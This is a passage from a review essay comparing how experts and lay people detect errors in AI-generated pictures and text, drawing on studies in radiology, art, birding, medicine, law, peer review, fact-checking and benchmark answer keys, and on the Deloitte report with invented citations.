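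The gap is wider in dentistry. *Current evidence of generative artificial intelligence*, a review of dental imaging, cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which orthodontists correctly classified 67.1% of side-view head X-rays as real or fake. Non-orthodontists classified 49.2% correctly, no better than guessing. The fakes came from a GAN, an older type of generator. Together, these results suggest that practice with a particular kind of image helps more than seniority, though the effect in radiology is small.

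Experts can also fail to tell real images from synthetic ones. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists judged whether MRI scans from a study of pituitary tumours were real or synthetic. They labelled about 19% of the synthetic scans and 17% of the real ones as synthetic. Their d′ of about 0.1 means they could hardly tell the two apart, and their c of 0.92 reflects a strong tendency to call scans real. The synthetic scans may simply have had no visible flaws for them to find.

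The table gives the rates for the main experiments, with values of d′ worked out from them.

| Material | Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art (Ha and colleagues) | 177 members of the public | 59% | 41% | 0.47 |
| | 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 1.38 |
| | 13 artists practised at spotting AI | 85% | 21% | 1.87 |
| Stock pictures (Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues) | 90 non-professionals | 60% | 25% | 0.93 |
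| | 71 visual professionals | 62% | 17% | 1.25 |
| Kidney tissue (Hartung and colleagues) | 290 untrained students | 55% | 46% | 0.23 |
| | 526 trained students | 69% | 31% | 1.01 |
| Chest X-rays (Wang and colleagues) | 4 radiologists | 45% | 8% | 1.31 |
| Various scans (Cronshaw and Williams) | 182 radiologists | 75% | 17% | 1.65 |

Expertise adds about 0.9 to d′ for art, 0.8 for tissue and 0.3 for stock pictures. The advantage is smallest where the professionals' training was least related to the subject of the pictures, but three experiments are too few to establish a pattern. These numbers also can't be used to rank radiologists below artists, because some fakes are harder to detect than others. Each value pools the answers of a group, which usually makes d′ slightly lower than the average for individuals.

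### Judging what the picture shows

None of the experiments in the table asked participants whether the content was correct. Experts can read a generated image correctly without recognising that it is generated. *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals* showed four pathologists 80 images of kidney cancer, half of them generated. The pathologists did no better than chance at telling which were real, but they were right 92% of the time about whether the tumour was low-grade or high-grade, on real and generated images alike.

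The main answer key for the grades came from the researchers' own AI model, though using individual pathologists' grades as the key gave similar results. The generated tissue was also meant to be correct, so the experiment shows that the pathologists could interpret generated tissue but does not show whether they would have noticed errors in it.

One of the human paintings in Ha and colleagues' experiment showed a moonlit bedroom in which a window latch didn't quite line up with its shadow. Some of the 13 specialists noticed this and wrongly concluded that the painting was AI-generated. They had found a real error, but a human artist had made it. The experiment counted their answer as a false alarm, so its scores understate how good the specialists are at finding errors.

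Birdwatchers provide the clearest examples of errors in content. In *AI-generated images and their impact on birding* (*British Birds*), Menzie (2024) tested Adobe Photoshop's AI tools and explained what was wrong with the results. In one test, he cropped the right wingtip from his own photograph of a European Honey-buzzard and had Photoshop fill it in. He thought all three versions could pass as real at first glance.

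In one version, the outer flight feathers were oddly swept forward. In another, the dark bars on the feathers were much too strong. The third had one too many of the separate wingtip feathers that birders call "fingers". Unlike a sixth finger on a human hand, this is a domain error, and it is misleading because it broadens the wing to resemble that of another species, the Crested Honey-buzzard.

Menzie also noted that the faults became obvious when he compared the generated wing with the bird's other wing, which Photoshop hadn't altered. A lay reviewer could make that comparison too, but would first need a reason to suspect the wing.

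Viewers can't make such a comparison within his picture of a Black Redstart, a small bird. It had been standing behind a rock, and when Menzie had Photoshop remove the rock, the software invented the lower half of the bird and left out the red under the tail. He wrote that the bird looked very good "to the untrained eye". He also worried that a trained observer using online photographs to study how much red these birds have might notice the missing colour, not realise it was an editing error, and conclude that they had found an unusual individual, or even an undescribed subspecies.

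Birders' knowledge also has limits. Menzie generated a crested wading bird that matched no real species, and suspected that many birders would accept it as real if they saw it in a guide to a part of the world they had never visited. Unfamiliarity can also lead people to dismiss real birds as fake. Menzie had seen commenters accuse a photographer of using AI to make a picture of a Rufous-crested Coquette, a real and very colourful bird.

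These examples come from one expert, Menzie, who knew where the software had changed each picture. He didn't count how many birders would catch the extra feather or how many other people would miss it. The software is from 2024, and he expected it to improve quickly.

Sci-VBench comes closest to a measured comparison of experts and non-experts. It compared their ratings of generated videos but didn't count the errors each group found.

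Anatomical drawings would suit a direct test. Researchers could give anatomists and other adults the same generated drawings, some with a muscle attached to the wrong bone, and ask them to point to any errors. Their answers would show whether they had found the misplaced muscle or rejected the drawing for another reason, such as skin that looks too smooth. Pictures of a culture would be harder to score. People who grew up in Ukraine and people who didn't could both judge the picture of servicemen in unusual uniforms. But people from the same culture can disagree about dress and custom, so the researchers would first need several people who grew up in Ukraine to agree on the errors.

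Until there are more results of that kind, the authenticity experiments support only the inference that experts probably find more domain errors than lay reviewers do. The artists explained their decisions partly by pointing to such errors, and someone who doesn't know how watercolour behaves can't notice when a picture gets it wrong.

Experts' advantage could be quite different from the values in the table. It may be larger for judging accuracy, since an image's artificial overall look can help an untrained student guess that it is fake but doesn't help them find a misplaced structure in a kidney. But it may be small for errors like the honey-buzzard's wing, which a careful lay reviewer can find by comparing the two sides of the picture.

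## Experts and lay people checking text

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited books that don't exist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report to check whether the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework was working as intended. The framework governs penalties for jobseekers on welfare who don't meet their obligations. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the false references, which came to light only after an academic in the field read the report.

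### What the academic noticed

Chris Rudge researches health and welfare law at Sydney University. Cyber Daily, a technology news site, reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released related letters and a list of examples that a journalist had sent it in August.

The list includes two books credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of which the report cited on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither exists, but she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

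The false references looked complete, with an author, a title, a publisher, a year and page numbers. Someone who knew Crawford only as a writer on the rule of law would have found the titles plausible. Rudge knew the people who write about Australian welfare law, so could expect to have heard of a colleague's book about Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits.

A lay reader could have confirmed the error by looking for the books in a library catalogue, but Rudge's knowledge gave him a reason to look. The letters don't show whether anybody at Deloitte or the department tried to find the cited works. As with REI's bicycle, perhaps nobody checked.

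Deloitte's staff apologised and at first described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. In September the firm told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse computer code. It complained that nobody had told it AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

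That was about 22% of the total fee of A$440,000 (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2025). Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The revised report appeared in early October, "quietly" according to Fortune (2025), with new footnotes and a corrected summary of a Federal Court case. The original had also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations.

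### Medical answers

Experiments can show how lay readers respond to text that experts have already assessed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. The study later appeared in *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

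Four doctors rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then picked 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers written by doctors, and showed each lay participant a random ten of these 90, each with its question.

One group of 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.04, close to chance. They rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

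A second group of 96 people judged the answers themselves, without knowing the source.

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

These readers called 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers invalid, and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Counting those judgments as flags gives a d′ of about 0.5, so the readers may have had a little ability to tell the two apart. They were very reluctant to reject AI answers (criterion about 1.4), although they rejected 19% of the doctors' answers. Shekar and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference in validity only between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers.

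In one of their examples, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The AI answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by placing a drainage tube between the ribs. The AI's answer sounds careful, and a reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to object to it.

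In another example, a patient described a pacemaker that "performs" 87% of an elderly person's heartbeats. The doctor pointed out that a pacemaker sends small electrical shocks to the heart muscle rather than performing heartbeats. The AI accepted the description and gave general advice about drug interactions.

The doctors' ratings should be read with caution, though. The low-accuracy class includes doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones, because three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough to put an answer there. The doctors also seem to have known they were rating an AI. When three of the four later rated the HealthTap doctors' answers, knowing who had written what, they scored the AI answers significantly lower. Six other doctors rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy.

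Some of the answers that lay readers wrongly accepted might therefore have satisfied a doctor who didn't know an AI had written them. The experiment is good evidence that lay readers rarely reject a medical answer that reads well, but weaker evidence about how many serious errors they miss. It also can't be used to calculate d′ for the doctors, because their own ratings determined which answers counted as correct.

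GPT-3 is now very old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients. Real patients might know more about their condition and read more carefully, or they might be more eager for an answer.

### Legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers answered the ones in their specialisms. Each participant read one answer to each question, nine by the model and nine by the lawyers.

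In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. Those who didn't know the source gave the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a repeat with new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. The preference was small but statistically significant both times. Among people who knew the source, the ratings were 7.42 and 7.30, too close to show a real difference.

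In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each text was to have come from a lawyer. Given one randomly chosen text from a lawyer and one from the model, a participant would give the lawyer's text the higher rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (a d′ of roughly 0.3). People could therefore tell the two sources apart slightly better than chance, but they didn't use that ability to avoid the model's advice.

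Schneiders and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of the answers, so none of this shows that participants preferred wrong advice, though some of the published examples do suggest a gap in accuracy. One person asked about a council that had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. The model treated the refusal as binding, cited "Sections 106 and 14" of planning legislation, and advised the person to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material don't matter unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

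If the lawyer is right, a reader who followed the model's answer could lose a fence. Someone who doesn't know about the height rule would see two confident answers that both cite planning legislation, and participants saw only one of them.

In a traffic question, a man's father was said to have broken "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated that name and described the offence as causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer had to assume which Act the father's notice referred to, and remarked that the question said he "rode" over a speed bump although he seemed to have been driving a car. Like the doctor with the pacemaker, the lawyer found a problem in the question before answering it. An answer that repeats the questioner's misunderstanding will seem natural to a lay reader who shares it.

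### Programming answers

Programmers have missed errors in text about their own trade. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. In its user study, 12 participants overlooked the errors 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time.

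The error rate is only of historical interest, since coding is one of the areas where models have improved most. The participants also knew how to program, so they weren't fully lay reviewers. But even an experienced programmer may never have used the language or library in a question, and is then close to a lay reviewer, much like the bicycle mechanic looking at a ship.

A reader can test code by running it, which is an advantage over medical or legal advice. Running it reveals crashes, but if the code runs smoothly and calculates the wrong tax, the reader can spot the error only if they already know what the tax should be.

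### Experts and lay raters on newer systems

In a study of AI answers to people seeking emotional support, experts agreed with each other much more than lay raters did. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had both groups rate how far answers soothed, reframed or endorsed. Agreement between pairs of experts was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

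Agreement among the lay raters was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. These values are intraclass correlations, while the experts' scores are weighted kappas, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But the 0.08, for endorsement, means that lay people barely agreed with each other about it. That matters if a chatbot encourages someone in a harmful belief, because the user may experience this as kindness.

However, two people can reasonably differ about what comforts them, and there is no correct answer to check them against, so low agreement doesn't by itself show error. The experts themselves agreed only modestly on endorsement, which suggests that it is hard to judge even with training.

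*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) had no lay group but shows in more detail how experts check text. The experts tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers, and they actively looked for errors. One checked whether information came from a paper's text or its figures, and went back to the paper to see whether the system had used the right section. Another noticed that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. A reader from outside the field could have understood the answer without seeing the contradiction.

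### What lay readers go by

A reader who can't judge the content of a text can still judge the writing. Fluent prose, correct legal vocabulary and a long list of sources used to be reasonable signs of knowledge, because a person who could produce them had usually spent years in the field. Language models easily produce all three whether or not the content is right, so these signs are now much less reliable. Readers who have always relied on them may still do so.

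Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied this with answers from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Three evaluators assessed the answers in three rounds without knowing which chatbot had written them, and two analysts then looked for patterns in the evaluators' comments. The first round asked about real events and the second about everyday problems. The third used trap questions, which mentioned events and documents that don't exist.

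The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references. One complained that a response was too brief, although the analysts considered it clear and complete. Gemini answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words and the French chatbot LeChat answered it in 386, but Gemini's answer was not correspondingly better. Several answers with irrelevant or inaccessible sources still scored well for credibility.

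In one trap, the chatbots had to describe changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this contradiction. Noticing it took no special knowledge, so the omission was a lapse of attention, or of what the first section called everyday sense, rather than a failure to see a domain error.

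The study is very small. Its evaluators and analysts were all members of the research team and academics in communication technology, so they don't represent the public. They also reported being overwhelmed by the work, which would make anyone rely more on appearances. Oliveira and colleagues didn't vary length while holding quality constant, so they can't show that length caused the higher marks.

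They do cite a supporting experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which longer answers made people more confident in a language model even when those answers were less accurate. Expressions of certainty such as "I am sure" also increased trust. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had already found an effect of wording in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had models write more and less assertive versions of their output, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people thought they saw.

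But people don't always prefer the longer text. In the legal experiments, the lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and the model's 124, yet participants were more willing to act on the model's. The model's answers were also harder to read, scoring 72 on the Lix readability index, where higher scores mean harder text, compared with 57 for the lawyers' answers. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this.

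The AI's and the doctors' medical answers didn't differ significantly in length or measured reading ease, but participants said the AI's were easier to understand. The doctors had typed theirs for a website, and one published example contains "circulaiton" and "gt" for "get". A spelling mistake is weak evidence of poor medical skill, but it is one of the few faults in a medical answer that any reader can see.

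So no single feature explains these preferences. Readers seem to judge a text by whatever cues it offers, which may be polish in one case and difficulty in another. Confidence is probably the most misleading cue, because experts often hedge. A lawyer who says that an argument is "hard to make" is giving useful information, but readers may prefer a model's answer that doesn't mention the problem.

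### What a search exposes

Lay readers can make up for some missing knowledge by looking things up. This works much better for some errors than for others.

| Error | What a search turns up | What the reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's two invented books by Crawford | No such books, only blog posts with similar titles | Whether the books are missing from the catalogue or were never written |
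| An invented quotation from a real judgment | The judgment | Whether those words appear in it |
| A summit on AI and democracy that never took place, which Gemini described | Real documents about AI and democracy | Whether any of them mentions the summit |
| LeChat's use of flight rules to answer a question about a bus refund | Rules about refunds for flights | Whether they also apply to buses |
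| An article that Deloitte cited for a point it doesn't make | A real article in the journal | What the article argues, and whether that supports the report |

The invented books are the easiest case, but a search can still make a genuine work look invented, because many genuine works are old, obscure or missing from online catalogues. The journalist wrote only that one of the other cited articles "does not appear to exist". The evidence about Crawford's books was better because people could ask her about them.

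The error in the last row is much harder to catch. Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney, who writes on social security law, under the wrong title but with the right journal, year, volume and issue. A lay reader who looked it up would find a real article by Carney on automation and social security, and might correct the title and move on. According to the list, Deloitte used the article to support design principles such as modularity, but in it Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The reader would have to follow Carney's argument to see that it doesn't support those principles.

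The model's advice about the fence has the same problem. Section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 is real and easy to find, but it deals mainly with agreements that bind developers to provide something, such as affordable housing, in connection with a planning permission. A reader who checks only that the section exists will trust the advice more, and even a reader who opens it has to work out that it doesn't apply to an ordinary garden fence.

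Omissions are even harder for lay readers to catch, because they leave nothing to search for. The fence advice doesn't mention the height rule, and a homeowner won't look up a rule they have never heard of. An expert can notice that something is missing because they already have some idea of what the answer should contain.

People also need time and a reason to look things up, and separate experiments have measured how much search and other aids improve their judgements. Search helps most with checking whether something exists. Once a model can search the web and cite real sources, a larger share of its remaining errors will probably be of the kind in the last row.

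### Text compared with pictures

Text should be easier to check than a picture. For example, the sentence "Dominique Charrier rode a wave of about 20 metres at Nazaré" makes three main claims, about who rode the wave, how high it was and where it broke. A reader can check each one separately, using words from the sentence as search terms.

A picture of the same ride shows hundreds of details at once, including which foot is in front, which way the wave is peeling, where the lip is pitching, how the spray falls and whether there is a leash. A writer who doesn't know which ankle the leash goes on can leave it out, but an image generator has to draw the ankle with or without one. The viewer then has to put each detail into words before checking it, and a non-surfer who doesn't know the word "lip" can hardly look up whether the lip is in the right place.

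That advantage shrinks in a long document. Deloitte's report ran to at least 88 pages, and checking every claim in it would take weeks. A reviewer has to choose which claims to examine, and choosing well is part of an expert's skill. Rudge could stop at a name in a footnote, but another reader would have had to check every footnote to be sure of finding the same one.

Checking the parts of a text separately can also hide an error. The two mutually exclusive states in the scholarly answer might each have passed such a check, and so would the Carney article and the sentence it was meant to support. In both cases the mistake is in how the parts fit together, as it is in a picture where a ship and its two wakes are all drawn well.

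Text also gives lay readers fewer visible signs of error than pictures do, where a warped hand can alert them to a problem. Current language models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, so a wrong answer about a lung looks as polished as a right one. If anything, the typing mistakes in these experiments were in the doctors' answers.

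## Where experts miss errors too

Experts, like everyone else, miss some errors and flag some correct material as wrong. How often they do either depends on what they are looking for, how much they check, and whether someone has already suggested an answer. Researchers have rarely tested experts on generated pictures that contain domain errors, so most of the evidence comes from studies of experts reviewing medical scans, fingerprints, journal articles and AI-written answers.

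### Things experts aren't looking for

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing one slice of the body. Each radiologist scrolled through five scans containing about ten nodules each. The researchers had hidden a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five slices.

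Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) didn't report the gorilla. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and that eye tracking showed 12 of them looked directly at it. All of them saw it when they looked at the image again after the experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*.

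The same radiologists found 55% of the nodules they were asked to look for, while 25 adults with no medical training found 12%, National Geographic reported. Four radiologists and none of the untrained adults noticed the gorilla, but four is too few to show that the radiologists were better at noticing it.

Anyone can recognise a gorilla, so it is not a domain error. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a more realistic test, in which 50 radiologists looked for nodules in chest scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes, but 66% of the radiologists didn't report the mass and 30% didn't report the lymph nodes. Years of experience didn't predict who would notice them. Hults and colleagues suggest that more radiologists missed the mass than the lymph nodes because they were searching inside the chest wall and the mass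 lay outside it.

Radiologists seem to miss far fewer lesions when they are told what to look for. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of MRI scans missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients, a hit rate of 65%. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60, or about 93%. But every patient had a lesion, so we can't tell from these figures whether the instructions also caused false alarms.

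*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of experts and novices, with 1,153 participants. Among the novices, 62% missed the unexpected object, compared with 56% of the experts. After weighting the studies, the researchers estimated that the odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts as for novices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't establish that experts notice more.

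Results varied widely between individual studies. During a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers and 58% of trainees missed a gun on the dashboard. But certified anaesthetists watching a video of a simulated operation missed more than medical students did, including movements of the patient's head.

In nine of the 14 comparisons, the unexpected thing was relevant to the experts' own field. Together, these nine showed no clear expert advantage in noticing it, though Ekelund and colleagues warn that the comparisons are few and small. They suggest that experts often have no attention to spare because the main task is still hard for them. The radiologists, for example, missed 45% of the nodules they were trying to find.

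A later experiment showed that expertise can even make people less likely to notice something. Forty professional fingerprint analysts in Australia and 40 novices judged whether pairs of prints matched. In the last pair, the researchers hid either a small gorilla near the edge of a print or a large one across most of it. They made the large gorilla look like thickened ridges, which analysts learn to ignore because ridge thickness varies with finger pressure.

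The table gives the results for the two experiments with hidden gorillas.

| Task | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules | 55% | 12% |
| Noticing the gorilla in the lung scan | 17% | 0% |
| Judging correctly whether fingerprints match | 93% | 69% |
| Noticing the small gorilla in a fingerprint | 30% | 20% |
| Noticing the large gorilla in a fingerprint | 10% | 45% |

The analysts missed the large gorilla more often than the novices, even though they spent about twice as long on that pair of prints. The analysts never wrongly declared a match, while the novices did so for about a quarter of the prints that came from different people. The gorilla result is less secure, because only 20 people from each group were shown the large one. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when only people who mentioned the gorilla before the researchers asked were counted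 as having noticed it.

Experts can therefore be much better than novices at finding the errors they look for but no better at noticing others, because their training teaches them where to look and what to ignore. The physicists in Feil and Mestre's experiment who noticed a swapped diagram while explaining it fit this account. The change had spoiled their explanation, whereas the gorilla didn't interfere with counting nodules.

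The same could happen with a generated picture. A surfer asked whether a wave could break in a certain way will study the lip and the pocket, and may overlook a leash on the front ankle. The surfer knows the leash belongs on the back ankle and would probably spot the error if asked to check it.

### Checks that experts don't make

Experts also miss errors because checking takes effort. Two experiments at the medical journal *BMJ* tested peer reviewers, who assess articles before publication. The researchers inserted mistakes on purpose, called *planted errors*, and counted how many reviewers caught each one.

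Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to an article and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of them on average. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave about 600 reviewers three articles with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors per article, or roughly 30%, and training made little difference.

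These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject an article has little reason to list every other fault. But an editor who relies on the report won't learn about the errors the reviewer left out.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, ten scientists showed a similar pattern when they checked AI-written answers about their own papers. They had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their papers, then gave their reactions aloud while reading the system's answers for the first time.

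All ten experts noticed without prompting that the system had misinterpreted a paper. But when an answer included full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them. Another found a false citation by chance, because it got the expert's own name wrong.

The scientists then went through a list of 34 questions covering particular kinds of error, and at least five of them found invented citation details. They could have found these earlier but hadn't looked for them. The researchers suspected that the scientists didn't know how often language models invent citations, and that checking references was a burden when time was limited. The scientists also found going through the list tiring.

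The system used Mixtral, a small and now old open model, so its errors are weak evidence about current systems. The experts may also have found some of the extra errors because they looked at the answers a second time. But knowing a paper very well clearly didn't make the experts check an author's name or a page number. The errors they caught unprompted conflicted with what they knew, whereas a false citation can look normal until someone looks it up.

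This helps explain how false references can survive expert review even though they are among the easiest errors to confirm. In the Deloitte case, a welfare law expert who knew fewer of the cited authors than Rudge did would have had to look up the references, as a lay reader would.

### Suggestions from a machine

An aid that helps an expert with one task can make other things harder to notice. Hults and colleagues describe a test in which ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model head. Some had an ordinary view, while others saw the outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over the picture. Nobody had told them that the model also contained a loose screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position.

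The surgeons with the outlines steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 with the ordinary view. Later studies gave mixed results. In one, surgeons who only watched a video noticed foreign objects about equally often with and without an overlay. So the outlines may do the most harm when the surgeon is also operating the equipment.

Wrong advice from an AI can also mislead experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group that received unaltered advice scored 85% on average, while the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, but this evidently didn't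 fully protect them.

The trial was small and used written cases, so it doesn't show how often real patients are harmed. It also compared faulty advice only with good advice, so it can't show how much worse the doctors scored with faulty advice than they would have scored with none.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured whether experts recognised bad suggestions and whether they followed them. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to rate 12 teaching videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Each person scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

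The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points and, after removing unsuitable ones, kept 26 planted errors. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong but not that they had changed its scores. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the AI's sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the experts had some skill at telling wrong scores from sound ones but were reluctant to object.

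The experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They missed nearly half of the four-point errors even though these are the largest possible on this scale, turning the worst score into the best or the reverse.

These errors were in the AI's scores, not in the videos. Dong and colleagues had excluded any errors that a person could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. The 44% therefore measures how carefully the experts checked the scores against what they had watched, not how often they notice domain errors.

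The experts also did not adopt most of the false scores they failed to catch. When the AI's score was planted, they changed 21% of their own ratings, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the false score. They changed their ratings about as rarely when the AI was right. Each expert gave a rating before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to follow bad suggestions but also less likely to benefit from good ones.

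### When experts disagree

If two experts reach opposite conclusions about the same claim, at least one may have missed something, or both may have noticed the same problem but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to flag.

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims in AI-written answers about politics and current events. The specialists could look for evidence online and were told to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true if it was ambiguous. On a set of about 300 claims, their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on what type of source an answer cited was much higher, at 0.83.

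The specialists' recorded reasons also showed that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same government statements and still disagree about whether they justify saying "most states".

This is a difference in criterion, and it can make equally skilled reviewers disagree a lot. The invented expert from the earlier example catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound items. A stricter expert with the same sensitivity might catch 94% and wrongly flag 29%. If each checks 100 claims, 10 of which are false, the first flags about 17 and the second about 35.

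Wilde and colleagues also built an AI judge, a model that grades the output of other models, and compared its verdicts with the experts'. It tended to reject claims the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 of these disagreements and found that in 60% of them the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

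An expert can easily let the word "all" pass if the rest of the sentence is sound. But the 60% of conflicts includes both expert errors and cases where the experts followed their instructions to mark ambiguous claims as true and the AI judge didn't. The figure therefore can't be used to count the experts' errors.

The review also covered only claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, so it can't show whether the judge or the experts were more accurate overall. The researchers had built the judge themselves, which is another reason for an independent check.

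### When the answer key is wrong

To measure hit rates and false-alarm rates, somebody has to know which items are faulty. In most tests of domain errors, that person is an expert. If the expert misses an error while preparing the test, a reviewer who catches it will lose a mark for a false alarm.

Recent corrections to tests of AI models show how many mistakes an expert-made answer key can contain. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always make its answer wrong, so the share of wrong answers may be lower. These errors occurred even though the mathematicians had written the problems with great care and the test's value depended on their accuracy.

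SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that software developers had checked for OpenAI. Each task comes with automatic tests that decide whether a solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks and concluded that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

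The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed. Models keep failing a task if its test rejects correct solutions, so the audit was especially likely to include tasks with faulty tests. It found 82 of them. If none of the 362 unaudited tasks had the same fault, the share for the whole set would be about 16%. The true share could be higher, but it can't be worked out from the audit.

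Companies use the scores to compare their models, so people had good reason to look for these mistakes. An answer key for a small experiment with surfing pictures would probably get less scrutiny. A researcher could have several surfers examine each picture independently before the experiment, then recheck any "false alarm" that several participants reported. Rechecking would catch some errors in the key, but not those that everyone missed.

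### Experts in something else

Some apparent failures of expert review happen because the reviewer is an expert in a different subject. The judges who gave a prize to a generated picture of two surfers were photography professionals, which didn't qualify them to say whether the wave was breaking properly.

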